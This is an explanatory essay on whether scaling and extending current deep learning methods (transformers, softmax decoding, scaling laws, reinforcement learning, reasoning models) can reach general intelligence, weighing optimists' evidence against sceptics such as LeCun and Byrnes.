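# Can current deep learning methods lead to general intelligence, and do fixed model outputs limit new ideas?

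## How a neural network turns internal computation into outputs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Some researchers expect today's methods to produce one with more computing power and a number of additions, while others think a basic idea about how to build such systems is still missing. Part of the disagreement concerns the point where a network's internal calculation becomes an output. A language model ends every step by picking one item from a fixed list of text pieces, and a chess program ends by picking a legal move. Some sceptics hold that the list limits which ideas the system can have.

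### The network and its training

A neural network is a large arithmetical function arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple function. The results go to the next layer, and the last layer produces the output. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are noise. A training program then improves the weights by gradient descent. It measures the network's error on some examples as a single number, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error, and shifts each weight slightly in the better direction. By repeating this many times with new examples, a network can learn patterns such as the rules of grammar without a programmer writing them in.

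Most large language models are transformers, a network design introduced in 2017. Text enters as tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into the vector at each position, so the vector for "it" can reflect the noun that "it" stands for. A small ordinary network then transforms each vector separately. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes the whole network as taking in the beginning of a string and returning a probability for every possible next symbol.

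Training runs in stages, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, lay out with their formulas. Pretraining comes first and uses an enormous body of text. For a passage with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the aim is to make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Each term is the logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next, given everything before it. A probability of one half produces a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred produces a loss of 4.6. A shorter fine-tuning stage then applies the same formula to example answers to instructions.

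Both of those stages score a model against text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answer and receives a reward, usually one number at the very end. Gradient descent then makes the token choices behind high-scoring answers more probable. The reward can come from a second network trained on human preferences, from another language model acting as judge, or from an automatic test of correctness (a checkable reward), such as a comparison with the known answer to a math problem or a set of unit tests for code. Because a test of the final answer doesn't constrain the steps leading to it, training can reinforce steps that no person ever wrote down.

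Checkable rewards also helped to produce "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that these systems have become mainstream since January 2025. It also reproduces results for one model, s1, whose scores on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions rose as it used more computation on each answer. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, says that the stages after pretraining have begun to match and even exceed pretraining in the amount of computation they use. When training ends, the weights stop changing. A deployed model can use whatever is in its input, including documents fetched by a search tool, but it normally retains nothing from the work afterward. Continual learning, in which a system keeps what it learns from new experience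 during use, is mostly still a research goal.

Large networks, gradient descent, prediction followed by reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools: these are the current techniques whose reach is in dispute.

### From a vector to a token

Decoding converts a network's internal numbers into one chosen output. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) divides a language model into two parts. The backbone, which is nearly all of the network, converts the text so far into a single vector $h$. The unembedding matrix $U$, a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary, then converts $h$ into scores. A token's score is the dot product of its row with $h$, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A token whose row points in much the same direction as $h$ gets a high score.

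*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes for a small model, with a vector of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The table therefore holds about 38.6 million weights, and each pass through it yields 50,257 scores. These scores, or logits, can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

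$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{V} e^{z_k/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $V$ is the vocabulary size, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that is normally 1. The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes the results sum to one.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a toy example with a vocabulary of six words. Their scores are 0, −0.03, 0.21, 1.13, 1.305 and 0.525, which softmax converts to probabilities of roughly 0.09, 0.08, 0.11, 0.27, 0.32 and 0.15. The fifth word, "fox", has the highest probability. A program outside the network then chooses a word. It can always take the most probable one, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which selects "fox" about one time in three.

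Temperature affects how often the model samples unlikely tokens. With the same six scores, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "fox" to 0.46, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.24. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) repeats the common description of a higher setting as more "creative", and rightly keeps the word in quotation marks, because a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more frequent without changing the ranking of the tokens or adding new ones. Softmax by itself gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, and it cannot give any probability to something outside the vocabulary.

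The chosen token then joins the end of the text, the longer text goes back in as input, and the calculation runs again until the model produces a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} P(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

In the reinforcement learning terms used by Yang and colleagues, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. The action space, the set of outputs from which the system chooses at each step, is the vocabulary. The next state adds only the chosen token, and the 768 numbers are not used again once that token is produced. Later steps do use the internal vectors for earlier positions, but a program could recompute those vectors from the text and the weights alone. Anything that a model works out at one step and needs later must therefore either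 appear in its tokens or be something it can work out again.

### Moves and commands

Chess networks also score a fixed list of options. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, takes in a board position and produces a score for each of 4,672 conceivable moves, one for every pairing of a starting square with a type of movement. Nearly all of these are illegal in any real position, so ordinary code containing the rules of chess sets the scores of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. A second output estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses both outputs to explore many lines of play before the program selects a single legal move.

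Heninger, a sceptic who has written on AI for the research group AI Impacts, observes in *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas* (2024) that a network trained only on chess does not also play Yahtzee, and treats this as a narrow, technical version of a much larger claim about novelty. People who reject the larger claim can still accept the narrow one.

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal through repeated actions. The model still produces one token at a time from the same vocabulary, but its training has taught it to write some strings in an agreed format, such as the name of a tool followed by the details the tool needs. A surrounding program scans the output for that format and runs any matching string as a command. An instruction to delete a file, which would be harmless text in a chat window, therefore deletes the file when an agent writes it. The program then adds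 the result (an error message, a web page, the output of a calculation) to the model's input as more tokens, and the loop continues. An agent's action space, counted in tokens, is therefore no larger than a chatbot's, but what those tokens can do depends on the systems connected to the model.

### Scaling, extension and breakthrough

Reaching AGI could require different degrees of change to such systems. The smallest change is scaling alone, which keeps the same design and training recipe but uses more computing power, more data and bigger networks. Scaling is appealing because performance has improved with size in regular patterns, known as scaling laws. An extension keeps the basis of current techniques and adds something, such as a new training stage, a memory or a set of tools. A conceptual breakthrough would be a new principle of learning or architecture that no amount of scaling current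 techniques would supply.

Genewein and colleagues use a similar scheme, but call the middle grade "evolutions" and the last "paradigm shifts". They report fairly broad agreement that the present package will not reach human-level AGI as it stands. They list much longer working context, continual learning and sound decisions in interactive settings among the missing abilities, and class all of these as evolutions because large research communities are already working on them with the most advanced models. This criterion depends on what researchers are doing and has little to do with mechanism, so some of the placements are odd. They discuss Mamba, a sequence design that does away with the transformer's attention, under evolutions. They count world models, which are internal models that predict how an environment will change, as a paradigm shift if engineers build them in explicitly, but as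 an evolution if they emerge or join existing systems.

Others divide the positions differently. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, contrast "scaling maximalists" with "paradigm shift advocates". The second camp includes both people who want a radical departure and people who think that deep learning is sound and needs only some targeted innovations. These labels are hard to apply to Shane Legg, one of the people behind *From AGI to ASI*. In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a Google DeepMind podcast interview, Legg says that continual learning will take algorithmic and architectural changes as well as more data, and also that there is no fundamental blocker. The first remark could put Legg among RAND's paradigm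 shift advocates, but the two remarks together describe an extension of current methods.

People can also disagree about whether reasoning training counts as a new method. Someone who argued in 2022 that predicting text would never be enough can say that reinforcement learning was the missing piece, while someone who argued that deep learning would keep working can cite the same systems as support. They may agree about every experiment and differ only about what to call the result. Reasoning models use the same kind of network as earlier language models, with the same softmax over a vocabulary and the same gradient descent. They differ in the source of the training signal and the amount of text they produce before the answer. Reasoning training is therefore a large extension of the earlier methods.

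It is unclear whether memory will be an extension of current methods, because nobody has settled how it will work. Legg sketches a searchable store of recent experience, with some process that later trains its contents into the underlying model. If that is enough, continual learning is also an extension. But networks that learn new material by gradient descent tend to lose old material, which is called catastrophic forgetting. If solving this requires a different learning rule, the sceptics were right about something substantial.

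### What would count as AGI

Definitions of the goal vary at least as much. Legg's "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. Legg would test for it in two rounds. The system first faces a large battery of tasks for which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. Then a team with full access to its internals spends a month or two looking for any ordinary cognitive task that it fails. "Full AGI" covers everything human minds have shown to be possible, including new physical theories and great symphonies. Genewein and colleagues use a standard near minimal AGI, which is median human performance on most cognitive tasks.

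Heninger's definition is far more demanding: "Anything you can do, I can do better." Heninger calls it the Annie Oakley definition, after the song from the musical *Annie Get Your Gun*. It makes no exception for rare achievements, and Heninger says that a machine that could replicate everything anyone has ever done, but do nothing more, would still not be fully general. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also asks for more than typical performance. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports a proposed "Einstein Test", which would check whether a system that knew only the physics of 1911 could arrive at general relativity.

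Forecasts differ by decades depending on the milestone chosen. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Legg finds that people who give very different dates for AGI often mean different things by it, and sometimes expect much the same events. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training who look at the same data and use the same definition still reach very different conclusions.

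Whether a limit on new ideas would rule out AGI depends on how AGI is defined. Most people never invent a theory or a style of painting, so a system could pass Legg's minimal test without doing so either. In late 2025, Legg's list of missing abilities included continual learning and visual reasoning. If neural networks could only rearrange what they were given, the prospects for minimal AGI might barely change, but Heninger's AGI would be out of reach for any system built from such networks alone. AGI in the broad sense, meaning the full range of intellectual work that people do, is much closer to Heninger's more demanding definition, since some of that work consists of finding things nobody had thought of.

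## The case that extending current techniques is enough

In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, gave the name "prosaic" AGI to a system that can replicate human behavior but involves no qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Christiano put the chance of such a system above 10 percent, which was enough to justify alignment research on existing methods, and expected most of the training to be reinforcement learning. The main evidence was that, over thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well against approaches that depended on understanding how to think. The transformer came out the following year, but it hardly counts against the forecast, since it is a more efficient way of processing sequences and contains no theory of intelligence.

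In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues from the history of AI that building in human knowledge helps at first and then stops helping. Breakthroughs, in his view, come from general methods, above all search and learning, that can use more computation as it gets cheaper. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years building in human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with programs that learned by playing themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical models beat systems that contained expert knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract.

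People who expect extensions of current techniques to reach AGI (called optimists here, whatever they think of the consequences) rely heavily on this history, but they sometimes conclude too much from it. It favors general methods over hand-built knowledge, but doesn't show whether researchers already have all the general methods they need. Self-play and statistical speech models were once new methods, which researchers had to invent before cheaper computing could make them win. Sutton also ends his essay by asking for agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", a description that doesn't easily fit a network trained to predict human writing.

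### What ten times the compute buys

Sutton had a pattern but no numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied them by training transformers that ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion weights. They measured the average loss per token. With enough data and a well-chosen network size, the loss $L$ followed a power law in the amount of computation $C$:

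$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $C_c$ is a constant. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, from any starting point, and this held over eight orders of magnitude. The design of the network mattered much less. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent. They also warned that the curve had to flatten somewhere before the loss reached zero.

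Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and separated the sources of error:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word is never fully predictable. The other terms are the added loss from a finite network and finite training. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended making the network 5.5 times bigger and the data 1.8 times bigger, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended making both about 3.2 times bigger. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by comparing Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, with Gopher, which had used the same compute on 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens.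 Chinchilla performed better across a large range of tests.

Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the trouble to rounding and to a fitting program that stopped too early. Their refitted values are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. Compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so the formula gives the following for Chinchilla and for a run ten times as large:

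| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Penalty for finite network | 0.082 | 0.055 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Total loss | 1.974 | 1.921 |

The total loss falls by less than 3 percent, and the geometric mean probability of the correct token rises from 13.9 to 14.6 percent. But no model can remove most of that loss, and the rest falls by a third.

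Both sceptics and optimists can cite these figures. In *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, an interview recorded in May 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord says that halving the remaining error takes a million times the compute, which he calls quite bad scaling. That matches Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, since $2^{20}$ is about a million. But their formula has no term for error that more compute can't remove. With the refitted constants, halving the removable part from Chinchilla's level takes about fifty times the compute.

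How far the curves extend is also uncertain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the exponents as diminishing returns, since each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by a few percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different experiments produce different slopes. Optimists who extend the line by another factor of a million are assuming that the trend will continue, though that assumption has been right several times.

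### Why prediction might produce general abilities

Removing a third of the error may be a large or small improvement, depending on what the error consists of. The writer Gwern Branwen discussed this in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), after OpenAI announced GPT-3. That model had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and could learn a new task from a few examples in its input, although it was trained only to predict the next token.

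Branwen tracks a model's progress in bits per character, another unit of loss. Random guessing scores 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, learning spelling to between 3 and 4, and learning associations between words to below 3. Somewhere between 1 and 2 bits, the output sounds human for a few sentences. After that, large differences in understanding produce minute differences in the score. Always picking the right pronoun for someone called Janelle, instead of guessing, improves the score by less than 0.02 bits. People score around 0.7, and the remaining gap includes abilities such as remembering which characters have died or knowing that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt.

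A network could in principle fill that gap by memorizing, but Branwen argues that memorizing works best only at first. A table of a few thousand sums is easier to store than a method of addition, but internet-scale text contains far too many sums for a table, so continued training favors a network that adds. Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, cites an experiment that fits this account. Researchers trained a transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and could then reconstruct the position on the board from the network's internals.

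The strong scaling hypothesis, as Branwen states it, is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, bigger networks with more varied training will develop ever more sophisticated behavior, because that is the easiest way to do well on all of the data. In the weak version, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind at the time, researchers must still discover the right algorithm for each module and then scale it. The strong version leaves room for training beyond text prediction. Branwen speculated about a transformer trained on both video and text, serving as the backbone of a planning agent that is trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks, such as coding. The comment "Roughly, yes" was added to this speculation in October 2025.

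The optimists' argument now runs roughly as follows:

1. Good enough prediction requires the abilities that produced the text, so training at scale forces general abilities to form.
2. Confident claims that these networks would never do some particular thing have kept failing.
3. Whenever one way of improving the networks stopped paying, an extension took over.
4. The abilities that are still missing will therefore probably arrive in the same way.

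There is plenty of evidence for the second premise. Patel mentions a gap in common sense that the psychologist Steven Pinker found in ChatGPT and that GPT-4 closed about a month later. Patel's essay is written as a debate, and its sceptic takes it as a sign that language models cannot handle long tasks that GPT-4 could resolve only 1.7 percent of the problems in SWE-bench, a test made from real software projects. Models now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day. nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* predicted that larger models would produce more text that sounded like abstract reasoning and that "little will come of it". But the AI results from 2026 that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force. nostalgebraist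 was writing about bigger versions of GPT-3, however, and the forecast failed because of reasoning training, which came later, so its failure is weaker evidence about scaling alone.

Claims of this kind go wrong partly because a test can fail to reveal an ability the model has. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay, a writer called janus reported that GPT-3 sorted a list of five integers correctly 28 percent of the time with a plain instruction, 50 percent with ten worked examples, and 76 percent when the request was laid out like Python documentation. The documentation version gave no extra information about how to sort.

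Still, a list of refuted claims is a biased sample, because it includes sceptics' claims about abilities that models soon gained and leaves out the abilities they still lack. Repeated failed predictions are a good reason to distrust the next confident claim that models will never do something, but they are little help in judging which of today's missing abilities is the hard one.

### The shortage of text

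The supply of training data is the best test of the third premise, because sceptics predicted that it would limit progress. In Patel's debate, from December 2023, the sceptic estimates that training an AI to write a scientific paper would take about $10^{35}$ arithmetic operations. At twenty tokens per weight, the ratio used for Chinchilla, that means roughly $6 \times 10^{17}$ tokens. The sceptic estimates that the available text is 100,000 times too little, and adds that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could raise a model's underlying abilities.

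Patel's believer replies that reinforcement learning becomes practical once a model is right some of the time. If the model finds a valid proof once in a hundred attempts, training can reward that attempt, and the success rate may climb to ten in a hundred and then ninety. The model then moves on to harder proofs, so it produces its own training material and no longer depends on what people have written. Patel gave the believer's side 70 percent and the sceptic's 30 percent.

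Training on more text did run into a limit. Ord reports that OpenAI's next large model, later released as GPT-4.5, used ten times the compute of GPT-4 and disappointed the company. Similar reports came from its rivals in late 2024. The companies then put their additional compute into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning on each question, and progress sped up. So the sceptic was right about the limits of text but wrong about what was needed to get past them. Genewein and colleagues think that data which systems generate by acting, in simulation and in the real world, may overcome the data shortage fairly smoothly.

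This is only one example of an extension overcoming an obstacle, and the optimists' third premise is about every obstacle. But it was the obstacle that sceptics had called fatal, and the remedy kept the same networks and gradient descent.

### How fast the systems are improving

The research group Epoch AI measures general progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, the method estimates each model's score and each benchmark's difficulty together. It relies on models tested on several of the same benchmarks, which lets it compare models that have no benchmarks in common. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the units are arbitrary and only differences between scores are meaningful.

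In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The earliest of those reasoning models, o1-mini, scored about 137. At 14 points a year from there, the best score would have reached about 167 by early November 2026. In its November 11 newsletter, Epoch reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record. A week later, Epoch found that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that score.

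METR, an independent evaluator, measures models by their 50 percent time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half of the time. The horizon measures how long people take, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

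The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure METR researcher David Rein discussed on the podcast AXRP in January 2026. On November 20, 2026, METR put public models at up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. Another year at that rate would bring the horizon to around seven working weeks.

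Neither measure directly tracks general intelligence. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and a success rate of one half would be too low for most jobs. *Against the METR graph*, an article in the publication Transformer, objects to people sharing the chart as though it showed that AI will soon replace most knowledge workers. METR has also had trouble keeping its tasks long enough to test newer models. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its February progress report (METR, 2026), so it had to find longer ones. Epoch's index has the same faults as the benchmarks it includes, and Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years and that test questions leak into training data.

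*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that AI capability has no good scale. One more degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but nobody knows whether ten points on Epoch's index is the same amount of improvement at 140 as at 170. The shape of a curve therefore depends partly on the choice of scale. METR's horizons rise more and more steeply when plotted in hours, but Epoch AI's study of whether progress has accelerated takes their logarithm first, which makes the curve nearly straight. Lewis still accepts that models can be ranked. The systems of late 2026 are better than those of 2024 on nearly any measure, and the optimists' case depends on at least that. But neither chart shows where AGI would be, so neither shows how much of the distance to it these systems have covered.

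### The cost of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute for what it teaches a model. A model may write thousands of tokens before receiving a single score, whereas pretraining corrects it at every token. This didn't matter much at first, because reinforcement learning was such a small share of the training budget that companies could multiply it many times over without greatly raising the total. It now rivals pretraining, so multiplying it again would greatly raise the total. Ord calculates that increasing it by the same factor as companies already have would take about a million data centers and five times the electricity that the world generates in a year.

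Optimists reply that the energy needed for learning depends on how much computation each piece of learning takes, and that this keeps falling. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly rates: hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms need about a third of the computation for the same result. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. Most of the algorithmic gain has come from many small changes rather than rare breakthroughs, which supports the optimists' case. However, the longest records of such gains concern image recognition and language modeling, and reinforcement learning may not improve at the same rate.

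Running the models costs money too. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 reached its well-known score on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles at over $1,000 a question. Ord calculated that it made 1,024 separate attempts at each puzzle and wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, while a ten-year-old can solve one in a few minutes. But Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score has fallen by a factor of between five and thirteen each year since 2023. If the price fell tenfold each year, a $1,000 answer would cost $1 after three years.

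By Ord's arithmetic, companies are unlikely to repeat the jump of 2024 and 2025 simply by spending more. If this limit were already slowing progress, growth in Epoch's index and METR's time horizons should have slowed by November 2026, but it sped up. The slowdown may still come, and the optimists' case would then depend on either continued gains in efficiency or another extension of current techniques.

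### Better prediction and general ability

nostalgebraist's objection goes deeper than cost. nostalgebraist accepts that loss will keep falling with scale, that it might fall all the way to the floor, and that a perfect predictor of human text would have a large fraction of all human abilities. What doesn't follow is that models get smarter fast enough to matter. The abilities people care about could lie in a last sliver of loss that would take a hundred more factors of ten in compute to reach. Branwen felt the same unease, and compared the argument to a magic trick: there are other algorithms that solve intelligence in theory and need a computer bigger than the universe. In 2021 nostalgebraist could also point out that on most tasks GPT-3, working from examples in its prompt, did about as well as a specially tuned model 500 times smaller.

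Small improvements can matter a great deal on long tasks, as janus replied. Take a task of a hundred steps in which any mistake is fatal. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 percent it finishes 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, 90 percent of the time. nostalgebraist answered that writing ordinary prose also takes many steps and has improved smoothly, so the jump appears only while accuracy passes through the critical range for a particular task. These positions fit together better than the exchange suggests. If each step fails with a small probability $e$, a model reaches even odds of success at a length of about $0.69/e$ steps, and halving the error rate doubles the length. A steadily doubling time horizon is what one would expect as longer and longer tasks enter the critical range. (Real agents can notice and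 repair mistakes, which this simple model ignores.)

The original argument from prediction has nevertheless weakened somewhat. Branwen thought that a model that predicted text as well as a person would have to understand everything a person does. By 2023, Patel's sceptic could say that models already predicted the next token better than people did, yet they still failed at much ordinary work. If that is right, a low average loss was never enough, perhaps because predicting the next token is a strange task that people do badly, and most of the score comes from trivia.

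Reinforcement learning fixed this by scoring finished solutions. The optimists' case now depends on ability carrying over from tasks with automatic tests to tasks without them, rather than on lower loss producing ability by itself. METR finds that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, which is encouraging for this view. The evidence on learning on the job is less encouraging. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether a system gets better at a hard task through repeated attempts. The results suggested that current models struggle to do so.

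## The case that a conceptual breakthrough must come first

Most researchers who expect a conceptual breakthrough accept that current techniques can do a great deal, but they doubt that more computing power or further additions will supply what is missing. Yann LeCun thinks the missing part is a model of how the physical world behaves. Steven Byrnes and Rich Sutton point to the ability to keep learning after training ends, and François Chollet to the ability to learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples. Each expects today's systems to fail in particular ways, so their claims can be tested against recent results.

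### LeCun's case for world models

LeCun, who built the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s and later spent twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist, doesn't think large language models will lead to real intelligence. In November 2025 he told Mark Zuckerberg that he was leaving Meta, and his new company, AMI Labs, develops world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports the explanation he gave at a Paris conference in July. He said that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

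LeCun supports this with a comparison of quantities. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, at about 3 bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves have carried about 2 megabytes a second:

$$\text{model: } (20 \text{ to } 30) \times 10^{12} \times 3 \text{ bytes} = 60 \text{ to } 90 \text{ terabytes}$$

$$\text{child: } 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times 2 \text{ MB/s} \approx 115 \text{ terabytes}$$

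The child has therefore taken in between 1.3 and 1.9 times as much data as the model, but this narrow lead depends on how one counts. Visual data are highly redundant, since each moment looks much like the one before. A high-definition film streams at about 5 megabits a second, and at that rate 16,000 hours come to only 36 terabytes, which is less than the model's total. But text can be compressed too, to perhaps a third or a quarter of its size, and compressing both puts the child slightly ahead again. The difference is too small to give the argument much support.

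Comparing language alone gives a far bigger gap. A four-year-old has heard some tens of millions of words and can hold a conversation, while a language model reads hundreds of thousands of times as much. LeCun's argument implies that seeing and handling things may make up the difference, but people blind from birth also learn to talk and reason, and they know that a dropped cup falls, without any of those 115 terabytes. This suggests that the child's advantage comes less from the volume of visual data than from a better way of learning, or from something present at birth.

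Companies now also train their models on images and video. YouTube used to report that its users uploaded about 500 hours of video a minute, or 16,000 hours every 32 minutes. If only visual data were missing, an extension of current methods would supply it. LeCun's deeper objection concerns what a network should be trained to predict from video.

### Predicting in an abstract space

A language model can express uncertainty about the next token because softmax gives every token its own probability. No network can score every possible image this way, because even a picture of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors has $16^{4096}$ possible versions, or about $10^{4932}$. Engineers can instead have the network output a single image and train it to reduce the squared error of every pixel. But if a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the lowest average error comes from drawing a faint ball on both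 sides, which never happens. Training on pixels also rewards the network for getting the leaves in the background right, although nobody could predict them and hardly any plan depends on them.

LeCun's alternative, which he set out in 2022, is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder $f$, turns the current view $x$ into a vector and turns a later view $y$ into another. A second network, the predictor $g$, tries to calculate the later vector from the earlier one and, in versions built for planning, from an action $a$ as well:

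$$\text{error} = \lVert g(f(x), a) - f(y) \rVert^2$$

Because the error is the difference between vectors, not pixels, the encoder can discard the leaves and keep the position of the ball. But it can also reduce the error to zero by turning every view into the same vector, which would make the model useless. Designers prevent this in several ways, such as calculating the target with a slowly changing copy of the encoder or penalizing vectors that vary too little.

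In 2025 a Meta team that included LeCun tried this on robot arms. Their model, V-JEPA 2, trained first on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. To plan, the program encoded a photograph of the goal, tried out many sequences of actions inside the predictor, and carried out the first step of the sequence whose predicted result was closest to the goal. The arm picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar laboratories in 65 to 80 percent of attempts. Choosing an action took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a world model that generates video, which is good evidence that predicting in an abstract space takes less computation. But a million hours is more than sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, so children learn to move objects like cups from far less visual experience.

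Most video generators also avoid the faint double ball by picking one possible future at random instead of averaging them all, so the ball clearly goes one way or the other. They still have to compute all the detail, which makes planning with them slow, though the price of computation keeps falling.

Robotics is probably the area where LeCun's argument has the most support, since models passed professional exams years before any robot could reliably clear a table. Even there, people who extend language models have made progress. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) represented each robot movement as a string of eight whole numbers, so a model trained on web text and images could output movements the same way it outputs words. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor, which had no web training. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence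 used its π0.5 model to control robots that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from the training data. Like RT-2, π0.5 was built on a model trained on images and text. These robots did more varied work than the arms controlled by V-JEPA 2, but they learned from much more robot data.

AMI Labs had reportedly raised $1 billion in seed funding by July 2026, so it can test LeCun's idea on a larger scale. JEPA keeps neural networks and gradient descent but changes what the networks predict. If general intelligence turned out to require JEPA, the sceptics would be right that predicting tokens was the wrong basis, but most deep learning methods would still apply.

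### Why imitating a learner may not produce one

People keep learning at work for years, but deployed models lack this kind of continual learning. Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that this gap is more fundamental than the memory problem optimists often take it to be.

Suppose someone records everything a program does as it learns a game by trial and error, adjusting its weights over millions of steps. They train a transformer to imitate the recording, then freeze the transformer's weights. The transformer can copy what the program did at each stage, but the recording doesn't include the process that moved the program from one stage to the next. To continue the imitation, the transformer would have to match an improvement that came from millions of changes to the program's weights, without changing its own. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice.

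Byrnes illustrates the point with linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Suppose a company trained a language model on text from which it had removed all linear algebra and everything that depends on it, and then put several textbooks on the subject into the model's input. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books, because the subject's concepts build on one another. A sentence about eigenvectors makes no sense to a reader who doesn't know what a matrix is. A student learns the subject by rereading for weeks while her brain changes, but the transformer has only its fixed number of layers to process the text, and it starts over for every token.

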